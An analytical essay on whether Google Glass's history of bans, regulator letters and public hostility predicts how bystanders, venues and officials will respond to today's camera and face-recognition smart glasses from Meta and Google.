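# Face Recognition in Wearable Devices and the Consent of Bystanders: Is Google Glass a Precedent?

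## The devices and the people around them

Smart glasses have a camera, microphones and a link to software, now often an AI assistant. Google Glass, announced in 2012, was the first pair to become widely known. People ridiculed it, some venues banned it, regulators made inquiries, and Google stopped selling it to individuals in January 2015. Several companies now offer camera glasses that look like ordinary ones, and Meta has reportedly tested a pair whose sensors run all day so that the wearer can later ask what happened. Whether the response to Glass helps predict the response to these newer devices depends first on how the devices affect the people around the wearer.

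Suppose a woman wearing ordinary-looking glasses sees a man coming towards her in a railway station and cannot place him. The camera in her frames captures his face, software compares it with stored faces, and a quiet voice at her ear tells her his name and that, when they talked in March, his mother was waiting for an operation. She asks after his mother. The glasses record their five-minute conversation for next time. The man leaves thinking that she has a good memory. He does not know that software recognised him, or that she can search a record of what he said in March and today.

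Neither Meta nor Google sells anything that does all of this in December 2026, though engineers have built the parts.

The woman is the wearer, the person who wears and controls the device. The man is a bystander, as is anyone else the device sees or hears who did not choose to use it, including a friend at the same table. Her glasses are a memory-augmentation device, a wearable that captures or recognises what happens around the wearer so that she can recall it later. Most camera glasses on sale serve this purpose only weakly. A camera that records only on command keeps only what the wearer already thought worth keeping, and she can't predict what she will later want to recall. Continuous capture is attractive for this reason. It means sensing that runs by default, without a command for each photo or recording.

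### Wearable memory before smart glasses

The idea is older than Glass. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined the memex, a desk that would store all of a person's books, records and letters and retrieve them quickly. Around 2001 Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, set out to build something similar for his own life in a project called MyLifeBits. He scanned his papers and photographs and added e-mail, web pages and recordings of telephone calls. His colleagues Jim Gemmell and Roger Lueder wrote software that put everything in one searchable database.

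Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England, developed SenseCam in the early 2000s. The small wide-angle camera hung from the wearer's neck and took still pictures automatically, both on a timer and whenever its sensors detected a change, such as a change in light. Bell wore one and added its pictures to MyLifeBits, and researchers later tried the camera with patients with memory loss.

So a working device could capture continuously years before Glass. SenseCam's limits are more relevant to the bystander's position. The pictures stayed on the camera until the wearer moved them to a computer, and the camera did not identify the people in them. A photograph of a colleague could prompt the wearer's memory, but the wearer had to recall the name.

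### Kinds of device

Regulators tend to classify smart glasses by what they offer the wearer. CNIL's *Smart glasses*, a compendium the French data protection authority prepared in 2026 for its G7 counterparts, starts with basic models for calls and music. Standard models, the most common on the consumer market, add an AI assistant and often a camera. Augmented reality models also have a screen for messages or video, and mixed reality models place virtual objects in the physical scene. A more useful distinction for bystanders is what activates the sensors, which has little to do with whether the glasses have a screen.

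The wearer of Meta's current camera glasses starts each capture by pressing a button on the glasses' arm or saying aloud "Hey Meta, take a photo or video", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (2026). Somebody standing close might see or hear this.

Meta has already loosened this arrangement. Its live AI mode lets the assistant follow what the wearer sees without a wake word before every question. In September 2025 Meta put the limit at "an hour or two" of use, called all-day AI a technical challenge, and described an always-available assistant as the goal. A live session falls between a single photo and continuous capture, since one command starts a long stretch of sensing. Battery life seems to be the obstacle to longer sessions. *Smart glasses and data protection* (2019), a report by the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS),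 put the recording time of smart glasses at about an hour and predicted almost uninterrupted recording.

The Meta Ray-Ban Display, which Meta priced at $799, shows information in the lens and comes with a wristband that reads muscle signals, so the wearer can control the glasses with small hand movements. The wearer no longer has to touch the frame, which removes one of the few gestures a bystander could have noticed. *Snap's New AR Glasses Are Trying to Beat Meta to the Punch* (Pero, 2026) describes Snap's more expensive Specs, which sell for $2,195, have capabilities similar to those of a virtual-reality headset, and run programs that place virtual objects in three-dimensional space.

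Some wearables have a microphone but no camera. Aouf (2026) reported in *Meta unveils lightweight VR glasses and camera-free AI glasses at Connect 2026* that Meta showed a version of its Ray-Ban glasses without a camera in September 2026. These glasses cannot capture a bystander's face, but the microphone that the assistant needs to hear the wearer can also pick up other people's speech. Audio pendants, worn on a cord or a clip, work similarly. Limitless, a start-up that Meta bought in 2025, sold a pendant that recorded the wearer's conversations and turned them into searchable text. It stopped selling to new customers after the purchase. AI pins clip to clothing, respond to questions, and often have a camera, according to RTÉ's *All-Seeing AI*.

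Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that the directional microphones in Google's new glasses favour the wearer's voice by default. This design suits a command device, which takes requests for an assistant, but would be wrong for a memory device, which helps the wearer recall what the other person said.

### "Super-sensing" glasses

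The always-on design records without a command from the wearer. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of that story, the prototype collects audio continuously and takes a photo every few seconds, and the wearer can later ask an AI about what she saw or heard. TechRadar's *Meta’s super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works* gives everyday examples of what she might ask: whether there is milk in the fridge, which present a friend was hoping for, or the name of someone she has met and forgotten.

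Supplying that forgotten name would bring the prototype close to the scene in the station. This would not necessarily require face recognition, since software might find the name in a recorded introduction, and Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions no face recognition in the prototype. The reports establish continuous capture with recall, but not the further step of continuous identification.

Under the reported plan, Meta would not store the raw footage and audio, and the wearer could not access them. The recording light, a small outward-facing lamp meant to tell bystanders that a device is capturing, might stay off. Accounts differ on how settled this is. According to MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026), executives do not want the light on. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that they are discussing the matter, and The Decoder's *Meta tests always-on AI glasses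 that capture your entire day* mentions an internal debate over privacy and plans that could still change. All three rely on the same newspaper story and its unnamed sources, so they do not independently confirm it. Meta declined to comment on internal prototypes. Its spokesperson pointed instead to the company's Aria research glasses, which Meta says help the wearer without taking photos and videos as a traditional camera does.

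### What is on sale in December 2026

Meta has the widest range. Its Ray-Ban camera glasses reached their third generation in September 2026 (Schoon, 2026, *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*), and its display model has been in American shops since the end of September 2025. Google is about to return to the market. On 12 November it opened orders for glasses with a 12-megapixel camera, which it developed with Samsung and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). According to *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN report published by KSL, they go on sale on 10 December from $395, and Meta sold seven million pairs of its own glasses in 2025.

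Meta's camera glasses and Google's take photos and video when the wearer asks. Meta's all-day capture is a prototype.

Neither Meta nor Google sells glasses that run face recognition continuously. Shahram Izadi, who leads Google's work on its glasses, told CNN that the company has no plans to add face recognition to them now or in the future, KSL reports. Google's app store rules also forbid other developers from using the glasses' camera to identify faces in real time. Meta's position is less settled. It put face-recognition code in the phone app for its glasses but never activated it, then removed the code in June 2026, a day after WIRED revealed it, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

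A patent followed two months later. Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, described a system that would recognise the people at an event such as a dinner party, make a series of video clips and give the wearer a highlight reel of the night. Reyes (2026), in *Meta Files Patent for Facial Recognition, Automatic Recording of People*, highlighted its "memory recall" function, which appears to start recording automatically when it detects a person. This is the closest documented design to the woman's glasses in the station. However, companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent suggests that Meta is interested in the idea but doesn't show that a product is coming.

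The answer about Meta and Google covers only their consumer glasses, not every small maker or specialist device. The EDPS cites reports that Chinese police officers piloted glasses that matched people in a crowd against a remote database of suspects. Wearers can also add face recognition without the manufacturer. Help Net Security's *Smart glasses are back, privacy issues included* reports that two Harvard students showed that footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses could be sent to outside face-recognition systems to identify strangers in public.

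This limits what anyone can learn from the current disputes over smart glasses. In 2026, the public, venues and regulators are mostly reacting to cameras that work on command, as Glass did, and to face recognition as a reported plan or a demonstration. Hardly any of them have lived around devices that record continuously and also recognize faces.

### From the sensor to the server

Smart glasses may carry a satellite-positioning receiver and motion sensors besides the camera and microphones, and their radios also pick up signals. EDPS points out that other people's phones and gadgets regularly emit identifiers over Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which glasses can process. Glasses can therefore pick up data about a bystander who is never in the camera's view.

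The glasses usually send their data to the wearer's phone, although Snap's Specs are an exception, since they do their own computing. RTÉ calls the phone a conduit and adds that other apps on it may be able to access the same data, depending on the permissions the wearer has given. Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, used a test image to show that the code in Meta's app could recognise a face on the phone itself. Keeping pictures away from a company's server therefore does not by itself keep anyone anonymous.

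The last stage is the server, where much of an assistant's processing happens and where companies keep back-up copies. Google has placed a filter before this stage. When the wearer asks Gemini, Google's assistant, about the scene, the filter should redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Google also encrypts the data on the glasses and on the way to the phone or cloud. Pogorelec treats the redaction as a design intention and advises organisations to test it before they allow the glasses into a sensitive room. The redaction does not cover photos and videos that the wearer takes to keep, which still show everyone's face.

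People may view the footage that the glasses send to a server. RTÉ describes an investigation by two Swedish newspapers into Sama, a Kenyan contractor whose staff reviewed videos from Meta's glasses to help train its AI. Workers complained of seeing bank details, people on the toilet and people having sex. Meta says it blurs faces first, but the workers said the blurring does not always work. Sama has since lost the contract, for reasons Meta calls unrelated.

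Meta says, in Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary, that photos and videos stay private unless the wearer shares them, and that contractors may review what the wearer shares with Meta AI. The Kenyan episode is consistent with this rule only if giving a picture to the assistant counts as sharing it. Many wearers would not think of asking their own glasses a question as sharing a picture, and the people in the picture have no say.

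### Sensing, storing, identifying, sharing

This path combines four different acts. Sensing is taking in light, sound or radio signals. Storing is keeping a record of them. Identifying is working out whose face, voice or device it is. Sharing is passing any of this to somebody other than the wearer, whether a company, a contractor or the public. The woman's glasses sensed, identified and stored during one conversation, and if a server did the work, they also shared.

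Each can happen without some of the others. Live translation needs the microphone but not a lasting record. A holiday video stores a stranger's face without identifying him. Police glasses can identify a suspect without keeping a picture of anyone else in the crowd. In the Harvard demonstration, the glasses only filmed, and people were identified elsewhere after the students had passed the footage on.

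Identifying someone depends on having stored data about their face earlier. Face recognition software computes a list of numbers, called a template, from each face, and compares a new face with a gallery of stored templates. The man in the station was recognisable because his template was already in the woman's gallery.

Makers' promises to bystanders usually cover only one of these acts. Google's redaction makes it harder for Gemini to identify people but doesn't affect the photos a wearer keeps. Meta reportedly plans to store no raw footage, but if a wearer can ask in the evening what somebody said in the morning, some record must remain, perhaps a transcript, a summary or a list of people and objects. European regulators have long held that companies should delete raw sensor data once software has extracted what it needs, a principle that CNIL repeats. This protects a bystander less well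 here, because the wearer searches the extract, and a line of text about the man's mother is far easier to find than the same remark in a recording.

Bystanders often learn that they were recorded because the footage is shared. RTÉ reports that many women have described men approaching them on a beach or in a gym to ask for their number. The women found out weeks later, when they came across the video online, that the man had been filming. A memory-augmentation device that never posted anything would spare the man in the station that humiliation, but he would never find out that he had been recorded.

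## What happened to Google Glass

Google announced Glass on 4 April 2012 and ended sales to individuals on 19 January 2015. Hardly anyone outside the company had Glass in the first year, and only people Google had selected could buy it in the second, so most people who argued about it had probably never met a wearer.

### The device and its owners

Glass was a spectacle frame, at first without lenses, that held a camera, a microphone and a stamp-sized screen above the right eye. It worked with the wearer's phone and showed messages, directions and search results. The wearer controlled it by touching the side of the frame, or by tilting the head back and saying "OK Glass" followed by a command (Gershowitz, *Google Glass While Driving*, 2015). According to Google's *Tech specs*, the camera took 5-megapixel photos and 720p video, and the battery lasted a day of typical use but drained faster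 with video.

Glass could not have recorded its wearer's whole day. A video stopped after ten seconds unless the wearer extended it, and according to Google's help page, an extended video ran until the storage or battery ran out. In a March 2014 post reproduced by 9to5Google, Google put the battery's limit at 45 minutes and said Glass was not capable of always-on recording. Google also supplied no face recognition with Glass, so the device as sold could not have identified the person walking towards the woman in the station.

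People nearby could not easily check any of this. EPIC's *Google Glass and Privacy*, a page the American privacy group kept during the episode, explains that somebody filming with a phone has to hold it up, whereas a Glass wearer could start with a tap or a word. One developer had even written an app that took a picture when the wearer winked. Bystanders had to behave as if Glass might be recording even when it was not. EPIC also warned in 2013 that later versions could record all the time and identify people in the street by name.

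Few people had the chance to try Glass. Developers who attended Google's conference in June 2012 could order a test pair for $1,500, as Newsday's *Google Glass sales to begin by 2014* reported. Early in 2013, Google held a contest in which Americans explained in up to fifty words what they would do with Glass. It chose 8,000 winners, who also had to pay $1,500, according to CBS News' *Google picks 8,000 winners of "Glass" contest*. The first pairs shipped to developers on April 16, 2013, according to *Google Glass Starts Shipping to First Explorer Developers* (Weiss, 2013). Google called these early users Explorers. The American public could buy Glass from May 2014, still for $1,500, and British customers from June, for £1,000, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Google Glass rolls out 12 new updates* reported.

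Google did not disclose how many pairs of Glass it sold. In November 2014 Reuters put the number of people in the consumer programme at "tens of thousands" (*Google Glass future clouded as some early believers lose faith*, Fortune, 2014). Gershowitz cites an estimate of about 240,000 from June of that year, made by people with no access to Google's sales figures. The Reuters figure seems more reliable, since its reporter had interviewed the head of business operations for Glass. Even 240,000 would be less than four per cent of the seven million pairs that Meta sold in 2025.

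By then the consumer product was in decline. Nine of the sixteen app makers Reuters contacted had stopped working on Glass, Twitter had withdrawn, and used pairs sold on eBay for as little as half the list price. On 15 January 2015 Google announced that it would stop selling Glass to individuals in four days. *From 'Glassholes' to Privacy Issues* (Newcomb, 2015) reports that the company called this a graduation, moved Glass out of its research laboratory and promised new versions. How much public hostility contributed to the decision is disputed.

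### Two confrontations and a traffic ticket

In August 2026, Gizmodo looked for a case of a stranger punching a Glass wearer in the face, which many people remember happening, and could not find one. It did find two physical confrontations that had made national news, both in San Francisco in 2014.

The first involved Sarah Slocum, a technology writer who wore Glass to a bar called Molotov's at about 1:45 a.m. one night in February. A woman there told her "You're killing the city", a common complaint about technology workers in San Francisco at the time. Slocum said she wanted to get "this white trash on tape", and a man pulled the device off her face. Bracy's *Putting Google Glass on Ann Landers* reports that she recovered it. Slocum later said that she had started filming only after the other patrons insulted her. The video she posted shows two people waving their hands in front of her,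 but it does not show the man taking the device, which she said happened afterwards. According to one press report, a friend of Slocum's threw a punch at a heckler that night.

Kyle Russell, a reporter for Business Insider, had his Glass taken from him in April. By his own account, he was walking home after covering a protest against a Google executive when a woman put her hand on his face, shouted "Glass!", took the device and smashed it on the ground. SCL's *Google Glass* (2014), a list of incidents by a legal technology consultant, instead describes protesters snatching it during the demonstration. Slocum and Russell then appeared in a *Daily Show* segment that made fun of them both, which no doubt helped people remember the episode.

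These two cases are poor evidence of how people react to a stranger's camera. The quarrel at Molotov's involved both filming and resentment of the technology industry. Russell is not filming anyone in either version of his story, and the woman who took his Glass seems to have objected to Google.

The best-known legal case over Glass was about driving, not recording. In October 2013 a California Highway Patrol officer stopped Cecilia Abadie on a freeway in San Diego and cited her for speeding and for wearing Glass while driving. The officer relied on a law against having a video screen switched on where the driver can see it. In January 2014 the court commissioner, John Blair, cleared her of both charges because nobody had proved that the screen was on and there was too little evidence of speeding, according to WUNC's *'Google Glass Driver' Is Cleared In San Diego Court* (2014).

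Abadie's victory was narrow. Nextgov's *The First Google Glass Moving Violation Case Got Dropped* (2014) reported that Blair said he thought the law did cover Glass, so a driver with a lit screen might have lost. Gershowitz disagrees, because the law refers to broadcast or video signals and wearers mostly used Glass for messages, photos and social media. ABA Journal's *Driver ticketed for Google Glass acquitted, but 'the fun is just starting,'* pointed out that the ruling did not bind other courts.

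### Bans in bars, restaurants and casinos

The first bans on Google Glass came before customers had the device. In March 2013 the 5 Point Cafe in Seattle announced a ban to protect its patrons' identities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Glass Hits a Speed Bump in West Virginia* (2013). Google shipped the first developer pairs a month later, so the café had almost nobody to turn away, but the ban drew attention. SCL dates the earliest coffee-house bans to November 2012, which is hard to believe because Google had not yet shipped Glass to developers, and any ban that early could hardly have been enforced.

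In November 2013, staff at the Lost Lake Café ejected a diner who refused to take off his Glass. The owner had banned the device from both of his establishments. He cited table manners, comparing wearing Glass at dinner to using a phone. Newcomb reported that at least one strip club, in Las Vegas, made patrons hand in their Glass before entering.

The incident at Molotov's led to more bans. Daen de Leon, a San Francisco man, set up a website listing "Glasshole-free" places, using the popular insult for wearers, and eighteen places joined within a month. According to IPVM's *Is It Legal to Ban Google Glass?*, the bars told local papers that they did not know whether Glass was legal, but that it bothered customers, who disliked the thought of being secretly recorded. A campaign called Stop the Cyborgs supplied signs for owners to print. IPVM found a sign at one bar, The Willows, but does not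 mention any bar on the list that turned a wearer away. Owners risked little business by posting a sign because so few customers had Glass.

Casinos had firmer rules, which were meant to prevent cheating. New Jersey's gaming regulator issued a directive to keep patrons from using Glass, because a poker player could broadcast another player's hand to an accomplice, and casinos in Nevada introduced similar rules. Cinemas feared piracy. Casinos and cinemas would have had the same concerns even if everyone in view had consented to being filmed.

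Other reported bans were only plans or predictions. St Luke's Hospital in New York was considering a temporary ban while it studied the effect on patient privacy, and in July 2013 Britain's transport department thought a ban for drivers was "likely". Later lists tend not to distinguish these from actual bans. In a summary that Mondaq published in January 2015, lawyers at Morrison & Foerster wrote that banks, schools, museums and circuses had "rushed to ban" Glass, but didn't name any of them. Not every business was hostile. In May 2014 a San Francisco hotel offered a package for guests with Glass, which included instructions on how not to be a "Glasshole".

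Google had published similar advice early that year in a list of dos and don'ts. It encouraged wearers to ask permission and told them not to get "snappy" when people asked about the device. This left bystanders' consent to good manners, and Google had no means of checking whether wearers asked.

### Letters from legislators and regulators

Officials began asking questions within weeks of the first deliveries. On 16 May 2013, eight members of the US House of Representatives, all from the informal Bipartisan Privacy Caucus, wrote to Google's chief executive, Larry Page. They asked how Google would keep Glass from collecting data about people without their consent, whether the device could use face recognition to reveal personal information about anyone in view, and whether non-users could opt out. Google had given them some reason to ask about face recognition. Around the same time, Steve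 Lee, the product director for Glass, told developers that his team had "definitely experimented" with it and that he could imagine it existing, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Bipartisan Privacy Caucus Asks Important Privacy Questions About Google Glass*.

Google announced its policy on 31 May, before it had replied to the letter. In a post quoted in Biometric Update's *Google rules out facial recognition for Google Glass*, it told developers, "We won't be approving any facial recognition Glassware at this time". Glassware was Google's word for apps made for Glass. Google also said it would not add face recognition to its own products "without having strong privacy protections in place", and that this condition was several years old.

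Chapman (2013), in *Google nixes face-recognition features in Glass eyewear*, called this a concession to privacy fears. Google said people had expressed both interest and concern. The timing suggests that the letter from Congress had some influence, but Google did not say so. Google was restating its existing position on its own products, but its refusal to approve other developers' apps was new.

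The words "at this time" allowed Google to change its mind, as The Conversation's *Smile face recognition for Google Glass is here thanks to hackers* observed, and Google did not define strong privacy protections. Within days, on 3 June, George Jepsen, the attorney general of Connecticut, wrote to Page to ask for a meeting and for the terms of the restriction, including what protections Google would require before it permitted face recognition apps. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Jepsen Asks Google for Meeting, Information on Glass Privacy Concerns* (2013), he was the first state attorney general to raise privacy concerns about Glass.

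Google sent Congress a four-page reply dated 7 June. MarTech's *Google Tells Congress* reported that Google planned no change to its general privacy policy for Glass, though it was experimenting with a lock and wearers could already erase a lost device remotely. These measures protected the wearer's data. Joe Barton, the Texas Republican who co-chaired the caucus, said in early July that he was "disappointed" and that Google had left some questions unanswered, but he did not specify which. MarTech's writer thought that Google had answered all eight questions and that the politicians were asking about a device they did not have, which would change before it went on sale.

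By then Page had also received a joint letter from data protection authorities, sent on 18 June by Canada's privacy commissioner, Jennifer Stoddart, and 36 counterparts. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2013) published it in full. One counterpart signed for the Article 29 Working Party, in which the European Union's national authorities then met. The others came from Australia, New Zealand, Mexico, Israel, Switzerland and three Canadian provinces. The signatories complained that Google had not approached most of them and that they knew about Glass mainly from the media. They asked how Glass complied with data protection law, what information Google collected and shared with app developers, and what it was doing about "the surreptitious collection of information about other individuals". They also asked for the results of any privacy risk assessment and for a device to test.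 They understood that Google had decided against face recognition, and asked how it would handle the matter in future.

Google (2013) replied nine days later through Peter Fleischer, its global privacy counsel. He wrote mostly about the design of Glass, although the authorities had asked mostly about law and data. He wrote that a wearer had to speak or press a button to take a picture, and that either action lit the screen, which bystanders could see. Google prohibited app developers from turning the screen off while the camera was in use. Fleischer repeated the policy on face recognition and expected that some places would make their own rules for wearables, as they had for phones and cameras. He did not tell the authorities what information Google collected through Glass, and he did not offer them a risk assessment or a device.

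### NameTag

Google refused to approve face recognition apps, but wearers could install them without its approval. KQED (2013) reported that a demonstration of one, NameTag, was already online in December 2013. Its maker, FacialNetwork, said that the app would send a face from the Glass camera to a server, compare it with millions of records and return a name, more photos and social media profiles within seconds. Next TV's *Franken Asks App Developer To Delay NameTag Release* describes a database of faces built from social media, dating sites and a list of 450,000 registered sex offenders. The woman in the station used her glasses to recognise a man she had already met, whereas NameTag was for identifying strangers.

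Senator Al Franken, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, wrote to FacialNetwork in February 2014. He asked the company to delay launching NameTag until upcoming talks at the Commerce Department had produced best practices for face recognition. The Hill's *Sen. Franken has 'deep concern' about Google Glass app NameTag* reported that he argued NameTag should, at a minimum, identify only people who had given it permission. He feared that stalkers would use the app.

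Kevin Alan Tussy, the app's creator, wanted instead to include people by default and let anyone who objected opt out through a form on NameTag's website. He said that the app used only public information, that it would not show home addresses or private telephone numbers, and that it would help people check a date or a babysitter against the list of offenders. People who had never heard of NameTag would stay anonymous under Franken's rule, but under Tussy's they would be in the gallery until they learned of the app and opted out.

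At first, NameTag could hardly identify anyone. Android Central's *Sen. Franken's fear of Google Glass facial recognition app is premature* describes a test in which the reviewer installed the app with a few typed commands, without breaking into the device's software. When the servers worked, the app recognised the demonstration pictures that FacialNetwork suggested. It failed on the reviewer's own pictures of Bill Gates, George Clooney and Jennifer Aniston, apparently matching them with entries on the offenders' list. The wearer had to stand close and hold still, and Glass overheated after a couple of minutes. A false match with someone on that list could do a stranger serious harm, a danger that Franken's letter had not stressed.

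By September FacialNetwork (2014) reported much better results, releasing a video in which the app correctly identified twenty faces and searches took under a second instead of ten or more. Twenty faces chosen by the company are a weak test, and NameTag was still a trial version. In the same statement, the company disclosed that Facebook had sent it a letter demanding that it stop violating Facebook's terms of use, but denied any violation. Days earlier, Facebook had also cut off the login that people could use to prove their identity when opting out. The pressure FacialNetwork described came from Facebook's terms and from a senator's letter, which had no legal force.

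### Driving bills and the missing privacy case

State legislators came closer to restricting Glass for drivers than in any other setting. By mid-2014, legislators in Delaware, West Virginia, New Jersey, Wyoming, New York, Illinois, Maryland and Missouri had introduced bills against driving with it. Google lobbied against the bills in at least three of these states and argued that regulation was premature while so few people had Glass, according to CBS News' *Google lobbies against ban on driving with Google Glass*. Ira Silverstein, who sponsored the Illinois bill, rejected this argument because he thought Google obviously meant to sell Glass to everyone.

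WHYY's *Google lobbies Delaware's proposed Google Glass ban* reported that the Delaware bill passed its committee unanimously, but the bill then stalled. The Illinois bill died in committee. When Gershowitz published his survey in 2015, no state had specifically banned driving with Glass. He thought most of the bills were badly drafted because they prohibited "using" the device, and a police officer cannot see whether a screen is on. A driver could say the glasses were off, as Abadie had. Gershowitz preferred a ban on wearing Glass while driving, whether or not it was on.

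None of these bills would have protected a bystander from being on camera. Accounts from the time mention letters on that question, but no law, fine or court ruling. The Morrison & Foerster lawyers listed nearly every setback for Glass up to January 2015, even a vision study with three participants, and mentioned no privacy penalty or judgment. They could have missed a minor case, but a fine against Google over its most talked-about product would have been hard to miss.

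Authorities were generally willing to penalise Google. EPIC's page lists a $22.5 million fine from the Federal Trade Commission over advertising cookies and a $7 million settlement with 38 states, in 2013, over data that Google had taken from private Wi-Fi networks. Both cases concerned things Google had already done to a great many people, whereas Glass was still a test product when officials asked about it, and Google had kept the most contentious feature out of it. European authorities had even less basis for action, because the trial took place in the United States and British sales began only seven months before the withdrawal. If Glass is a precedent, it is one for public and commercial behaviour, because it led to no known decision on whether a wearer, or Google, needed a bystander's consent.

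### Glass at work

Google began looking for business customers before it stopped selling Glass to individuals. In April 2014 it launched the Glass at Work programme and offered some firms two pairs for the price of one. Fortune reported that by November Boeing and Taco Bell were testing or using Glass apps. CrowdOptic, whose software served surgeons among others, had customers in 19 American hospitals and expected 100 early the next year. Three of the sixteen developers in the Reuters survey had dropped their consumer projects to develop for business. FacialNetwork also planned a business app, HospitalityID, that would let staff in hotels, airlines and entertainment venues recognise their guests.

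Some of the problems Glass caused in bars don't arise at work. An employer decides who wears the device and for which task, colleagues can learn the rules in advance, and anyone with a complaint knows where to take it. Patients and hotel guests benefit less, since they have no more say over the camera than the drinkers at Molotov's had. Some hospitals gave Glass to surgeons while others were drawing up policies to restrict it.

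When Google stopped selling Glass to individuals in January 2015, Newcomb reported that the company was expected to keep supplying businesses. Google later sold an Enterprise Edition, and a notice on its old specifications page directs visitors to that version. It has since discontinued the Glass brand altogether, according to doc.surf's *Google Glass*.

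## The argument from Glass, and whether public dislike decided its fate

People who warn about today's smart glasses often cite Glass as proof that the public will not put up with them. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a study of camera glasses in China, write that tensions between wearers and bystanders have "repeatedly triggered public backlash and market withdrawals". Mark Andrejevic, a professor quoted in Monash University's *Monash experts*, counts Glass among the industry's "multiple failures" and expects a strong backlash against newer glasses, especially if they recognise faces. Neither spells out the reasoning, which has four steps:

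1. The public rejected Glass because it threatened bystanders.
2. That rejection, through venues and officials, stopped the product or reshaped it.
3. Today's devices are like Glass in the respects that mattered.
4. So the public, venues and officials will treat them as they treated Glass.

This is an argument by analogy from a single case, and the third step depends heavily on the first. Nobody can say whether the new devices resemble Glass "in the respects that mattered" without knowing why Glass failed. If it failed because it cost $1,500 and its battery ran down quickly, cheap glasses with a battery that lasts all day are unlike Glass in those respects, even if their camera is more intrusive.

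The word "precedent" also covers several claims that need different evidence. Someone who calls Glass a precedent may be predicting that people near a wearer will be uneasy again, or drawing the commercial lesson that glasses which make bystanders uneasy will not sell. They may instead mean that an institution can reuse a policy it wrote for Glass, such as a bar's sign or Google's 2013 refusal to approve face recognition apps. Google's app store rules for the new glasses resemble that refusal. Lawyers use the word most strictly, for a court decision that later courts must follow, and no known decision about Glass settled anything for bystanders.

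Strangers may dislike a product that sells very well, so the forecast can be right even if the commercial lesson is wrong. A casino can reuse its old rule regardless of how people feel about glasses.

### Why Glass failed

For most of the time Glass existed, the public could not buy it, so not buying it was not a rejection. Open sales in the United States lasted only about eight months, at a price that would have deterred most people from buying any pair of glasses.

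Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who championed Glass, has put much of the blame on manufacturing. Engadget's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin admits to 'mistakes' over Google Glass* quotes him in May 2025 saying he knew nothing about consumer electronics supply chains or how hard it would be to reach a reasonable price. He also mentioned a "technology gap" that has since closed, and praised a newer device for looking like normal glasses, without "that thing in front". Brin knew the project better than almost anyone, but Google was preparing to make glasses again, and a high price and an odd shape are faults a company can promise to fix.

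The New York Times published a long account of the failure in February 2015. According to Business Record's summary, reviewers complained of abysmal battery life and bugs, and called Glass "the worst product of all time". The summary also mentions strife inside Google and people's fears about privacy. Business Insider, drawing on the same account, reports that a former employee said the team knew Glass was nowhere near ready, but Brin wanted it in public so that Google could improve it with people's feedback. Journalists then reviewed a prototype as if it were a finished product.

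Even a reliable Glass might have struggled to find buyers, because few people could say what it was for. *Lessons from the Google Glass Debacle*, a Harvard student essay, argues that Google had a story about the future but no clear use for the device in the present. Most of the app makers who gave up on Glass in 2014 had a similar complaint, telling Reuters they had stopped because of a lack of customers or the limits of the device.

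Glass looked like a gadget strapped to the head, which embarrassed wearers but also warned bystanders that a camera was in the room. Makers have since hidden the camera in ordinary frames. These glasses are easier to sell because they don't embarrass the wearer, but bystanders are less likely to notice the camera.

Resentment of technology workers explains some of the hostility in San Francisco, where both of the well-known confrontations took place, but it cannot explain all hostility to cameras worn on the face. Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer who wore head-mounted computers for decades, reported that an employee at a McDonald's in Paris assaulted him over his self-built device in 2012, before Google had shipped Glass to outside developers. This is one incident, and the account is Mann's own.

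These explanations can all be true, and some of them work together. People will put up with hostile looks for a very useful device, but few will do so for one that gets hot, runs down and mostly shows messages already on their phone. Worry about bystanders probably helped make Glass embarrassing to wear, but Glass had enough other faults to fail without it. The first step of the argument is therefore too strong.

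The public had not plainly turned against owning such a device either. In surveys from the Glass period, 28 per cent of people in the United States and 27 per cent in Britain said they would consider buying one, according to B&T's *Google Glass: privacy concerns but Aussies would still purchase*. Far fewer would actually have paid $1,500. An even larger share of Australian respondents would consider buying Glass, but they also worried that other people's devices could make private actions public.

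### What bystanders said about early wearable cameras

News reports from the Glass period mostly describe people who were angry enough to make news. Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno (2014), in *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, tried to find out what everyone else thought. In the spring and summer of 2013, one researcher sat in Seattle cafés wearing a mock-up, a pair of video glasses with a dummy camera attached, and another then interviewed customers. They spoke to 31 people in twelve sessions across eight cafés.

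Sixteen of the 31 were indifferent to being near such a device, twelve reacted negatively and one positively. Eleven had not particularly noticed the glasses, even though the researchers had looked for people who had reacted to them or were likely to have seen them. Choosing people this way should have produced a more hostile sample than the room as a whole, so the amount of indifference is striking.

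Some indifferent bystanders still wanted a say in whether they were recorded. Seventeen people wanted a wearer to ask permission before recording them, seven did not care or preferred not to be asked, and the researchers could not classify the other seven. Only twelve people had reacted negatively, so at least five of those who wanted to be asked had not. Many people in a café may therefore want to be asked even if they say nothing. Some interviewees added that asking everyone would be impractical, or that they felt helpless to enforce their wishes.

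About half of the interviewees mentioned how subtle the recording could be. Eight said that people would not expect glasses to record because such glasses were rare, and one man thought people would be "clued in" if the glasses became popular. Others worried about identification. A foster parent feared that somebody might recognise her foster children in footage, and a woman who worked in social services feared violent ex-partners would use it to find their victims.

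Denning and colleagues warn that their counts are only a rough guide. The interviews took place in one city with many technology companies, and in cafés, where strangers expect to be seen. Most interviewees were also reacting to a device they had first encountered that day. The study is good evidence of the range of reasons people gave, but not of how common each reason was.

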